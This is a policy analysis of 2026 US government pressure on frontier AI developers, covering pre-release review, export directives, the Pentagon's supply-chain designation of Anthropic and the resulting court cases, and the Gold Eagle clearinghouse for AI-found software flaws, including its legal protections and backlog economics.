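The directive to Anthropic arrived two weeks before the preview and was still in force when the preview began. One of Axios' sources said that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before then, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they had decided to be stricter. Both points may be true, but OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor, and refusing would have been a considerable risk.

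### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy from it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March. The government had never before given an American company this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

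Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on the first, a military procurement statute concerning the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. She found that the designation did not meet that definition and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing it.

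On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon did not have to show malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence they accepted included Claude's refusal to answer questions from one agency's researchers and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

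The majority also saw no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that this conflicts with the California judge's findings on the same dispute. One designation is barred and the other stands, so the Pentagon can direct contractors to remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it, but Mondaq notes that a contractor has no duty to do so until a contracting officer instructs it in writing.

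Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request on 20 October, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that governments could use the precedent to punish "any company that falls out of favor". Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases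 since 2018.

None of this concerned review before release, but the appeals court read the 2018 Act broadly. Officials might therefore argue that a model they have not examined carries an unknown risk of manipulation, and exclude a developer that refuses review. That case would be weaker than the one the court decided, in which the Pentagon could cite actual refusals by the model and the company. An agency could probably achieve the same result more simply by buying only models that the government has reviewed. Either measure would hurt a company in proportion to its government business, but the company could still sell to everyone else.

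### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also puts pressure on developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry, which included Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents from companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a developer's false claims about its safeguards. It has no general power to approve AI models before release.

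An inquiry like this could give the government information that a company had declined to share in a review, but probably months after the model went on sale. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps coordinate AI policy and runs an investigation of the companies it affects. His dual role does not make the inquiry a penalty for refusing review, but a developer might still take it into account.

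### What refusal might cost

A simple model helps to show when a developer would agree to a review. Let D be the cost of taking part, mainly the sales lost if the release is late. Let L be the cost of some other government measure, such as an export directive, and p the chance that a refusal leads to one. Refusing then has an expected cost of p times L, and taking part is the cheaper choice when

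D < pL, or equivalently p > D/L.

Suppose that review costs a developer five days of a model's revenue and that another measure would cost 18. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the five-day figure assumes that most of a 30-day review overlaps with the company's own preparations. The developer would then expect to lose less by taking part if the chance that refusal leads to the other measure is above 5/18, or about 28 per cent. At 50 per cent, it would expect to lose nine days of revenue by refusing and five by taking part.

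The answer changes a great deal with the two costs. The last column assumes that officials kept a measure in place for 60 days.

| Days' revenue lost to review (assumed) | p needed if refusal could cost 18 days | p needed if refusal could cost 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 28% | 8% |
| 10 | 56% | 17% |
| 30 | Taking part never pays | 50% |

If a review delayed a release by 30 days, a company would lose less time by skipping it, even if skipping it were certain to bring an 18-day shutdown. The length of the review window therefore matters a great deal in a voluntary scheme. Officials can make participation worthwhile without threats by cutting the window from 90 days to 30 and testing while a company finishes its own checks.

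The formula assumes that a company that takes part is safe from other measures, but Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. If q is the chance that a participant faces such a measure, the condition becomes D < (p − q)L. With q at 10 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, p must be above about 38 per cent. Every directive against a company that has cooperated therefore weakens the reason to cooperate, unless officials are even harsher with companies that refuse.

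Nobody can measure p from the public record. As far as outsiders can tell, no developer has yet refused a review under the framework, and Commerce did not act against Anthropic for refusing one. The best evidence is Kessler's answer in July to Representative Ami Bera, who asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies that bypass the order's procedure now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. He did not say how likely the bureau was to use them, but a company's choice depends on its own estimate of p, and a vague threat from the official who runs export controls may be enough to raise that estimate.

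The model leaves out several costs and benefits. A leak during the review could cost a developer far more than a few days of sales, which is a reason to refuse. But cooperating may earn goodwill that makes it easier to win contracts or settle a later dispute. Liability could favour either choice. A developer might cite the government's tests as proof that it had been careful, but a plaintiff might use the testers' report to prove that the developer knew about a flaw. Days of revenue are also a crude measure, because a company that launches a week after its main competitor may lose customers for good, and customers who lose access to a model overnight may stop relying on its maker.

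Developers also differ in the probability (p) that they will be penalized for refusing review and in the loss (L) a penalty would cause. Export controls could cut a large American company off from its foreign customers and employees. A Chinese laboratory that releases its weights at home has little to fear from these controls, so pL is close to zero and even an undemanding review is not worth accepting. A small American company may reasonably expect officials not to notice it, and so assume that p is low.

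### Toothless, or a licence under another name?

Some critics think the scheme is too weak because any company can ignore it. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Other critics think the scheme is too strong. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the country had had an informal licensing system with no consistent rules since Mythos.

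The first criticism is correct about the text of the order, but it does not describe how the leading American companies behaved in the summer of 2026. OpenAI held back its most capable model for 13 days because officials asked, and Anthropic promised earlier access to its future models. Both companies sell closed models, employ many foreigners and have customers abroad, so they are unusually exposed to export controls. For foreign developers, and for models it reportedly leaves out, the framework is about as weak as its critics say.

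Supporters of the scheme answer the second criticism by citing section 3(c) and the absence of any penalty for declining. The lobbying firm BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, even for people who dislike the 30-day window. The source who defended the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such powerful models. When a Republican congressman suggested that Congress examine the bureau's policies more closely before funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

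These replies work for the framework but do not cover what Commerce did outside it. The letter of 12 June imposed an actual licence requirement. It did not breach section 3(c), because Lutnick acted under export law and the clause restricts only section 3. The clause therefore does not guarantee that a company will never need the government's permission.

An ordinary licensing system would also give companies some protection. The law would set out what an applicant has to show, officials would have to decide by a deadline, and a company could appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. It objected mainly to the procedure, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, similarly objected to making policy through private letters to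 individual companies.

The charge of informal licensing fits the known cases better than the other criticism does, at least for the few companies that build the strongest closed models in the United States. Those cases all predate the framework, which officials finished in August, and OpenAI agreed to the restriction on GPT-5.6 partly because it hoped for a more regular procedure. The charge would be weaker under the framework if a company could decline a review and release its model without any response from Commerce.

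## How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws

A review can show officials how well a model finds software flaws, while Gold Eagle is responsible for fixing the flaws the model finds. The Treasury and CISA attached Gold Eagle to a reporting system that researchers and companies already used.

### Reporting a flaw without helping attackers

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a software flaw at once, which alerts attackers before users can protect themselves, and keeping quiet, which leaves the flaw in place until someone else finds it. The finder privately tells the vendor (the company that makes the software) or the maintainer (the person who looks after an open-source project), and publishes the details once a patch is ready or an agreed delay has passed.

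A coordinator helps when the finder cannot reach the right person, or when one flaw affects many vendors. In the United States, CISA does this job. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* has five steps: collecting reports, analysing them, working out a fix with the vendor, giving users time to apply it, and disclosing the flaw. CISA wants the vendor, the finder and itself to publish at the same time.

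The parties communicate through VINCE, a secure website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA sponsors. Finders can use it anonymously, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) shows how one team, at Idaho National Laboratory, handles cases for CISA. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case, puts the finder in touch with the vendor and asks the vendor to confirm the claim. If necessary, a laboratory tests how much damage the flaw could do.

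Three public databases record the results. Each published flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-109618, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. According to CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, the basic record may not show whether attackers have used the flaw, so CISA publishes extra data. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products, but its coverage has shrunk. In April the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised companies to find other sources for fields that NIST now leaves empty. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used.

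### A wide mandate and a narrow tool

The June order gives the clearinghouse a much wider job than this, from coordinating scans to distributing patches. In July, officials promised to do most of that work at "a speed and scale never seen before" (White House, 2026).

On 14 August CISA announced a more modest system. Its fact sheet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes Gold Eagle as a "software capability" for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of reports. The table compares this description with the order and with what officials told reporters at the launch, as reported in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

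| Task | June order | Officials, 14 July | CISA, 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree who scans what | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Find flaws | Yes | Yes, with models such as Mythos | Not listed |
| Take in reports | Implied | Under way | Yes |
| Remove duplicates | Implied | Yes, in scanning and fixing | Yes, in reports |
| Confirm that flaws are real | Yes | Under way | Yes |
| Decide what to fix first | Yes | Yes, with government and industry engineers | Help with first sorting |
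| Write patches | Coordination only | Yes, with the same engineers | Not listed |
| Distribute patches | Yes | System for sharing findings unfinished | Not listed |

CISA may have been describing only the part of the clearinghouse it had built. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein lists getting confirmed findings to vendors and operators faster as another function. But as of early December, the government does not seem to have publicly described how Gold Eagle coordinates scanning or distributes patches, though its mandate includes both.

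Officials have also given two accounts of how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. In July, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that Carnegie Mellon had helped build the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, and the White House named VINCE as the entry point. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA said in August that Gold Eagle was an additional channel for reports, and that qualifying reports would become cases in VINCE. CISA also told people to keep using VINCE for "traditional" disclosure. The most likely reading is that a researcher who finds one flaw reports it to VINCE, while a company whose model has produced hundreds of reports sends them to Gold Eagle.

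### One flaw from report to patch

There is no public account of a real flaw going through Gold Eagle, so the example here is invented. Its steps are based on officials' statements and CISA's existing practice.

Suppose a bank runs a frontier model over an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. According to the model's output, a specially made file causes the library to write data outside the memory allocated to it. The bank's engineers report this to Gold Eagle with the affected version, the location of the fault in the code and the file that triggers it.

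Three companies may scan the same software library and report the same flaw. Their reports can look different if one company's model traces the flaw to the function that crashes and another's traces it to an earlier function that passed on the wrong size. The clearinghouse has to recognise that one patch would fix the flaw in all three reports, or it will send the maintainer duplicates. Merging reports of two separate flaws is a worse mistake, because one of the flaws may go unfixed. CISA has not explained how its software distinguishes duplicates from separate flaws.

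In the next step, validation, a person or program opens the file in a sandbox to see whether the library really crashes, then checks whether an outsider could get such a file to a working system. A crash that only an administrator can cause is usually a minor problem.

If the report meets CISA's requirements, it becomes a VINCE case and goes to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the institute's team of disclosure analysts, who contact the library's maintainer. The maintainer may be one volunteer with a day job, whereas a large software company has a security team to receive such messages.

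The case also needs a priority. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. At the launch, a senior White House official said that government and industry engineers would decide priorities and help with fixes. Both statements can be true if software does the first sorting. The administration has not published its criteria, the number of engineers or the names of their employers.

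The maintainer then writes a patch, or accepts one from somebody else, and tests that it does not break anything. Gold Eagle has no power to make a vendor or volunteer fix anything, as Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* points out.

Distributing a patch is hard because hundreds of products may contain copies of the library, and each vendor has to release its own update. Vendors need advance warning, but every extra person who knows about the flaw could leak it. In July, officials were still working on a way to share findings without leaks. Once the patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so the library's users have to install the update quickly.

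In October, attackers tried to exploit a software flaw after word of it leaked. OpenAI's AI had found the critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 69 per cent of websites, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*. The leak came on 20 October, before the planned disclosure, and the patch followed the next day. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said his company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the hours before the public announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports his figures for the attempts that followed: tens of thousands within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions. None of the coverage mentions Gold Eagle, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse had any part in the response.

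### A queue with assumed numbers

Speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. For example, if the clearinghouse received 1,000 reports a week and software removed the 40 per cent that were duplicates, analysts would have 600 left to check. If they could check only 400, the backlog would grow by 200 a week. After ten weeks it would contain 2,000 reports, and a new one would wait about five weeks to be checked.

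If the clearinghouse then doubles its capacity to 800 checks a week, the backlog shrinks by 200 a week and disappears after another ten weeks. In this example, 60 per cent of the unique reports describe real flaws, and maintainers can fix 150 flaws a week.

| Per week | 400 checks | 800 checks, while clearing the backlog | 800 checks, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique reports arriving | 600 | 600 | 600 |
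| Reports checked | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Change in unchecked reports | +200 | −200 | 0 |
| Real flaws sent to maintainers | 240 | 480 | 360 |
| Flaws fixed | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Change in unfixed flaws | +90 | +330 | +210 |

The extra analysts clear the clearinghouse's own queue, but maintainers still fix 150 flaws a week, so their backlog now grows by 210 a week instead of 90. Knowing about more flaws does help maintainers if they choose well which ones to fix. Suppose a tenth of the 360 flaws, or 36, are really dangerous. Maintainers who picked at random would fix about 15 of these each week, while those with a perfect ranking could fix all 36 and 114 others.

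CISA's narrow tool could be useful because it removes duplicates. With the same numbers, the first backlog would grow by 600 a week instead of 200 if analysts had to check every duplicate by hand. Removing duplicates slows that growth as much as doubling the number of analysts would.

Figures from existing reporting schemes suggest that 1,000 reports a week is a reasonable assumption. HackenProof, a platform that pays people to find flaws in cryptocurrency software, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,400 a week, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. Volume at HackerOne, a larger platform, grew by 22 per cent in that quarter. At that rate, the 600 unique reports would rise to 893 within six months, exceeding even the doubled capacity.

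Checking is becoming easier to automate, however. HackenProof said in October that AI was sorting 70 per cent of its submissions without human help. Fixing has been much slower. *Gold Eagle*, a July essay by Luta Security's founder Katie Moussouris, cites Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had reported. The record showed patches for 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws, or about 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in the example. Many of those reports were only a few months old, and Moussouris complains that Anthropic had not kept the record current, so the true share may have been higher.

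The example treats all maintainers as one team, which makes it too optimistic. In practice one volunteer may get fifty reports in a week while a well-staffed company gets none, and the company's engineers may not know the volunteer's code.

### Ranking flaws, and the federal deadlines

The simplest ranking uses severity, a score from 0 to 10 for how much harm a flaw could do and how easily. The two PHP flaws that CISA listed in October each scored 9.2 because an attacker could run code on a web server without logging in. But a severe flaw on a machine with no network connection may matter less than a moderate one on a public mail server, so a good ranking also considers exploitability (whether attackers can use the flaw reliably, or already do) and exposure (whether they can reach the machine).

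CISA turned these ideas into a rule on 10 June, eight days after Trump told it to issue directives for civilian federal networks. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, has agencies set deadlines by asking four questions about each flaw and each affected machine:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
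- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The four answers can combine in 16 ways. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. If all four answers indicate the highest risk, the agency has three days to patch the flaw and must also carry out "forensic triage", a search for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. An agency can gain time by reducing the risk, such as by taking the machine off the internet.

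CISA's guidance sets a schedule for those three days. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, staff should work out whether the short deadline applies. Within a day they should save any evidence of a break-in that a restart could erase, and only then install the patch. They have until the end of the third day to report what they found.

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must follow the new timelines from 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, set the same December date for its providers, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers must assume an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it cannot. The directive does not bind the military, private companies or state governments. CISA official Butera told AFCEA that the agency's authority extends only to the civilian executive branch, though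 it encourages everyone else to follow the directive.

CISA was already setting short deadlines in the autumn. The dates below come from MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* and Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Ivanti Connect Secure lets staff log in to a company network from outside.

| Flaw | Entered the catalogue | Deadline | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
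| Two PHP flaws | 26 October | 29 October | 3 |
| Ivanti, CVE-2026-111357 | 30 October | 2 November | 3 |
| Ivanti, CVE-2026-118527 | 30 October | 13 November | 14 |

The Ivanti deadlines show how the ranking works, since two flaws in one product received different deadlines on the same day. They also show a weakness in the ranking, because attackers had used both flaws together with a third, so a flaw that looked less urgent by itself was part of the same break-in.

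The PHP deadline fell eight days after the patch because the three-day limit started only when CISA added the flaws to its catalogue. On 21 October, CISA had urged everyone to patch immediately, so agencies could act before the deadline. The delay may have done little harm. The security company CrowdStrike said on 23 October that it had seen probing and failed attempts but no successful attack. It explained that an attacker would have to adapt the exploit to each version and application.

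That finding complicates the directive's third question, since an attack that is easy to automate against one PHP system may need manual work against another. For each CVE, CISA publishes its own answer to every question except the one about exposure. Moussouris argues that two or possibly three of the four criteria depend on the organisation, so no central office can set one order of work that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She seems right about exposure and partly right about automation, whereas the catalogue question has the same answer for every organisation.

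Gold Eagle also cannot use the directive to rank most of its cases, because a flaw that a defender's model has just found usually has no CVE identifier and is not in the catalogue. Officials have to estimate how soon an attacker might find the flaw, which is harder than recording that an attacker has already found it.

Setting a deadline does not guarantee that even known flaws will be fixed on time. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws with no patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that federal agencies were already missing deadlines for the more than 1,600 flaws in the catalogue. The security company Tenable cites a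 Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of exploited flaws in 2025 than in the year before, when they fixed 38 per cent.

### Specialists' doubts and officials' answers

Most of the specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August thought Gold Eagle might help a little but could not do what the White House had promised. Several had a commercial interest. Moussouris advises organisations on disclosure, and Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, whose Athena project also coordinates responses to flaws. Alex Stamos is security chief at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code. Their criticisms differ enough that self-interest is unlikely to explain all of them.

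Moussouris said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Officials respond that software will do more of the work. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, CISA promised new tools to support VINCE as the volume grows. HackenProof's experience suggests automated sorting can work. But the White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which implies no new money for the cases that need a person.

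The critics agree most about the strain on volunteer maintainers. Many open-source volunteers already had more reports than they could handle, and a clearinghouse that confirms flaws faster will send them more. Krell said coordination does not create the engineers needed to deploy fixes. The best official answer is the July promise that government and industry engineers would help with fixes. Enough engineers would address the problem directly, but CISA did not repeat the promise in its August description. Moussouris wants governments to fund the maintainers and consider making commercial vendors liable for flawed software.

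She also criticises the joint advice on disclosure that the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published the day after the launch, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It leaves out the international standard for how an organisation should handle reports after receiving them. She co-wrote that standard, but her criticism is fair, because a company can have an excellent page for reporting flaws without fixing any of the flaws reported.

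**Overstated promises.** An agreement about who scans what binds only its participants, and researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought a more realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc expected most people who find flaws to report them directly to the vendor or maintainer and to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination. He also thought worries about validation were a bit out of date, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

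CISA partly concedes the point about scale by saying that Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts, not replace them. At the Black Hat security conference in August, its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", acknowledging that nobody can fix everything. Besides Athena, the many private efforts include the Linux Foundation's Akrites and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, all started within about a month of Gold Eagle. On 10 August, California announced its own programme to find flaws in state systems and important infrastructure.

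**Leadership.** Stamos argued that Congress had already given this job to CISA, and that the administration should restaff it instead of building something new. Moussouris added that researchers had trusted CERT/CC for decades and had no such relationship with the Treasury. The case for the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* infers from the department's statements that it will focus on financial institutions at first. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, which would partly answer the objection.

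A store of unpatched flaws from many companies would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack a thousand organisations when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Her worry became more pressing in November, when the Treasury's financial crimes unit was investigating unauthorised access to some of its systems. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists intrusions at several other federal bodies that month. No report links any of these incidents to Gold Eagle. The number of companies that take part will depend partly on how the clearinghouse protects their submissions and whether they risk legal trouble by making them.

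The strongest support was for telling people about patches. Lorenc said that telling people what they can do about a flaw is "a really important role for the government." Officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting and could use that to decide which warnings to send first. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that small operators such as local governments would gain most, because they cannot find and assess these flaws themselves. The government has shown less evidence of a working system for telling people about patches than for any other part of the mandate.

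### No published results

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but gave no number. By early December 2026, the White House, the Treasury and CISA appear not to have published how many reports the clearinghouse had received, how many flaws it had confirmed or how many patches had followed. Officials could release these totals without identifying any flaw, and HackenProof and HackerOne already publish figures on their volumes.

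In July, Moussouris asked for a baseline recording the share of flaws fixed, the time taken to patch them and how often the same bugs return, measured before and after a new programme starts. A count of reports would be a poor substitute, because it would rise as more people used AI to look for flaws, even if nobody fixed them. The median time from a report to an installed patch would be more useful, with separate figures for volunteer projects and commercial software.

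## Confidentiality and legal protection for companies that report flaws

Gold Eagle can process only the flaws that companies choose to report, and a company may have good reasons not to report one. Suppose a bank uses a model to check a vendor's payment software and finds a way to forge transfers. Its contract may forbid it to discuss the code with anyone but the vendor. Customers who later lose money could use the report to prove that the bank knew about the flaw, and regulators could ask why it kept using the software. If the bank warns rival banks and they agree on a date to take the product offline, its lawyers may worry about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. If the report leaks before a patch is ready, thieves could use it to exploit the flaw.

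### What the 2015 Act covers

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and with one another. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as an attacker's probing of a network, a method of exploiting a flaw, or a security vulnerability. A defensive measure is a step that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. This would normally include a patch, but it excludes tools that damage someone else's computers without consent.

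An AI-found flaw that nobody has exploited appears to qualify as a cyber threat indicator. The legal definition of a vulnerability covers any attribute of software that "could enable or facilitate" the defeat of a security control, even if no attack has occurred. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) confirms that a vulnerability requires no adverse impact, and gives the example of a software publisher that shares a flaw it has discovered in its own product. The definition does not depend on whether a person or a model found the flaw.

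The Act may not protect everything in a report, because it covers only what is necessary to understand the flaw. A model's full log could include thousands of lines of a vendor's code that are not needed for this. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The definitions do not settle whether a company is still protected if it mistakenly reports a vulnerability that does not exist, and AI tools produce many such reports.

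| Worry | Protection under the Act | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the report | No liability for sharing that follows the Act's rules | Lawsuits over the flaw itself, or over failure to fix it |
| Regulators | They may not use a report to take enforcement action over the sender's lawful activities | They may use it to inform cybersecurity rules, or learn of the flaw elsewhere |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose | Agreements on prices or customers |
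| Public records requests | Exemption from federal and state disclosure laws | Leaks and theft |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing with the government does not waive them | Information the company fails to mark as proprietary |
| A vendor's contract | None that clearly overrides it | A claim for breach of confidentiality |

When a company sends information to the federal government electronically, the shield against lawsuits generally applies only if the company uses the Homeland Security Department's process. That process includes an automated feed, a web form and an email address, and the guidance also recognises other programmes of the department. CISA is part of the department and runs an intake for Gold Eagle, which makes coverage more likely. But a bank that emailed the same report to an official at the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, might keep the exemption from public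 records requests and lose the shield. The 2015 Act allows the president to designate a second agency outside the Pentagon to run such a process. There is no public sign that Trump has designated the Treasury.

Regulators are a particular concern for banks because one of their supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury. According to a July article on Mondaq, supervisors might eventually regard taking part in Gold Eagle, or at least considering its information, as part of sound risk management. The Act bars federal agencies from requiring a company to share indicators or making a grant or contract depend on sharing them, but a supervisor's expectation could pressure a bank without breaking that rule.

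Companies had no published terms to consult when Gold Eagle opened. The law firm K&L Gates wrote in The National Law Review in July that the administration had not explained which confidentiality protections applied to submissions. In September, Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies to start with the 2015 Act and to look to contract terms if they were unsure the Act covered everything they planned to do. The government does not appear to have published standard terms since.

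### A law renewed a few months at a time

The Act's main provisions originally ran for ten years, and Congress has renewed them only briefly since.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, in the law that ended a government shutdown |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
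| 2 September 2026 | Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended it to 11 December 2026 |

The February law applied retroactively from September 2025, so it also covered the earlier gaps, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), another Wiley Rein note. Congress did not change the substance of the Act.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will not support a long renewal of the information-sharing law unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past work by the agency CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that Paul had blocked every long-term extension (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing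 law* that the administration itself has asked for a simple renewal.

Supporters have tried to bypass Paul by using the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House version would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate version has no such section. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep Section 1706.

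As of 4 December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire in a week. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a bill that would fund the government and might also include the defence bill, according to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*. Negotiators had not released a text. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some leaders on spending opposed combining the two, and that a dispute over money for the war with Iran threatened both. A new stopgap funding bill could renew the Act for a few months. The White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

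A long renewal may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* names Maggie Hassan as the incoming chair of Paul's committee, and she has co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension without changes.

It is hard to say how much another lapse would harm Gold Eagle. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which industry associations wrote that the administration had "made clear" that the clearinghouse depends on the Act. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse apparently had little effect on actual sharing. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call much the same, though he thought the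 uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations that were not already sharing.

That effect would hurt Gold Eagle more than an established group, because Gold Eagle has to attract companies that have never reported a flaw to the government. The Act continues to cover information shared before it expires, but a report sent during a lapse would be protected only if Congress again renewed the Act retroactively.

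### Unpatched flaws in one place

Legal protection does not prevent attackers from stealing the reports. A typical submission includes a file that triggers the flaw, so an attacker who stole it could start developing an attack immediately. If the clearinghouse has ranked the flaws, the attacker could also see which ones are worth exploiting first. A report that names a bank or power company as its source can also reveal which software that company uses.

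Attackers have stolen confidential flaw reports before, and apparently used them. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had broken into a privileged account on its bug-tracking system and read 185 non-public reports. Of these, 53 described severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed when the attacker saw them. The other ten were potentially useful to the attacker, and Mozilla believed one had been used against Firefox users. The account's owner had reused a password from another website. Mozilla responded by cutting the number of privileged users and limiting what each could do.

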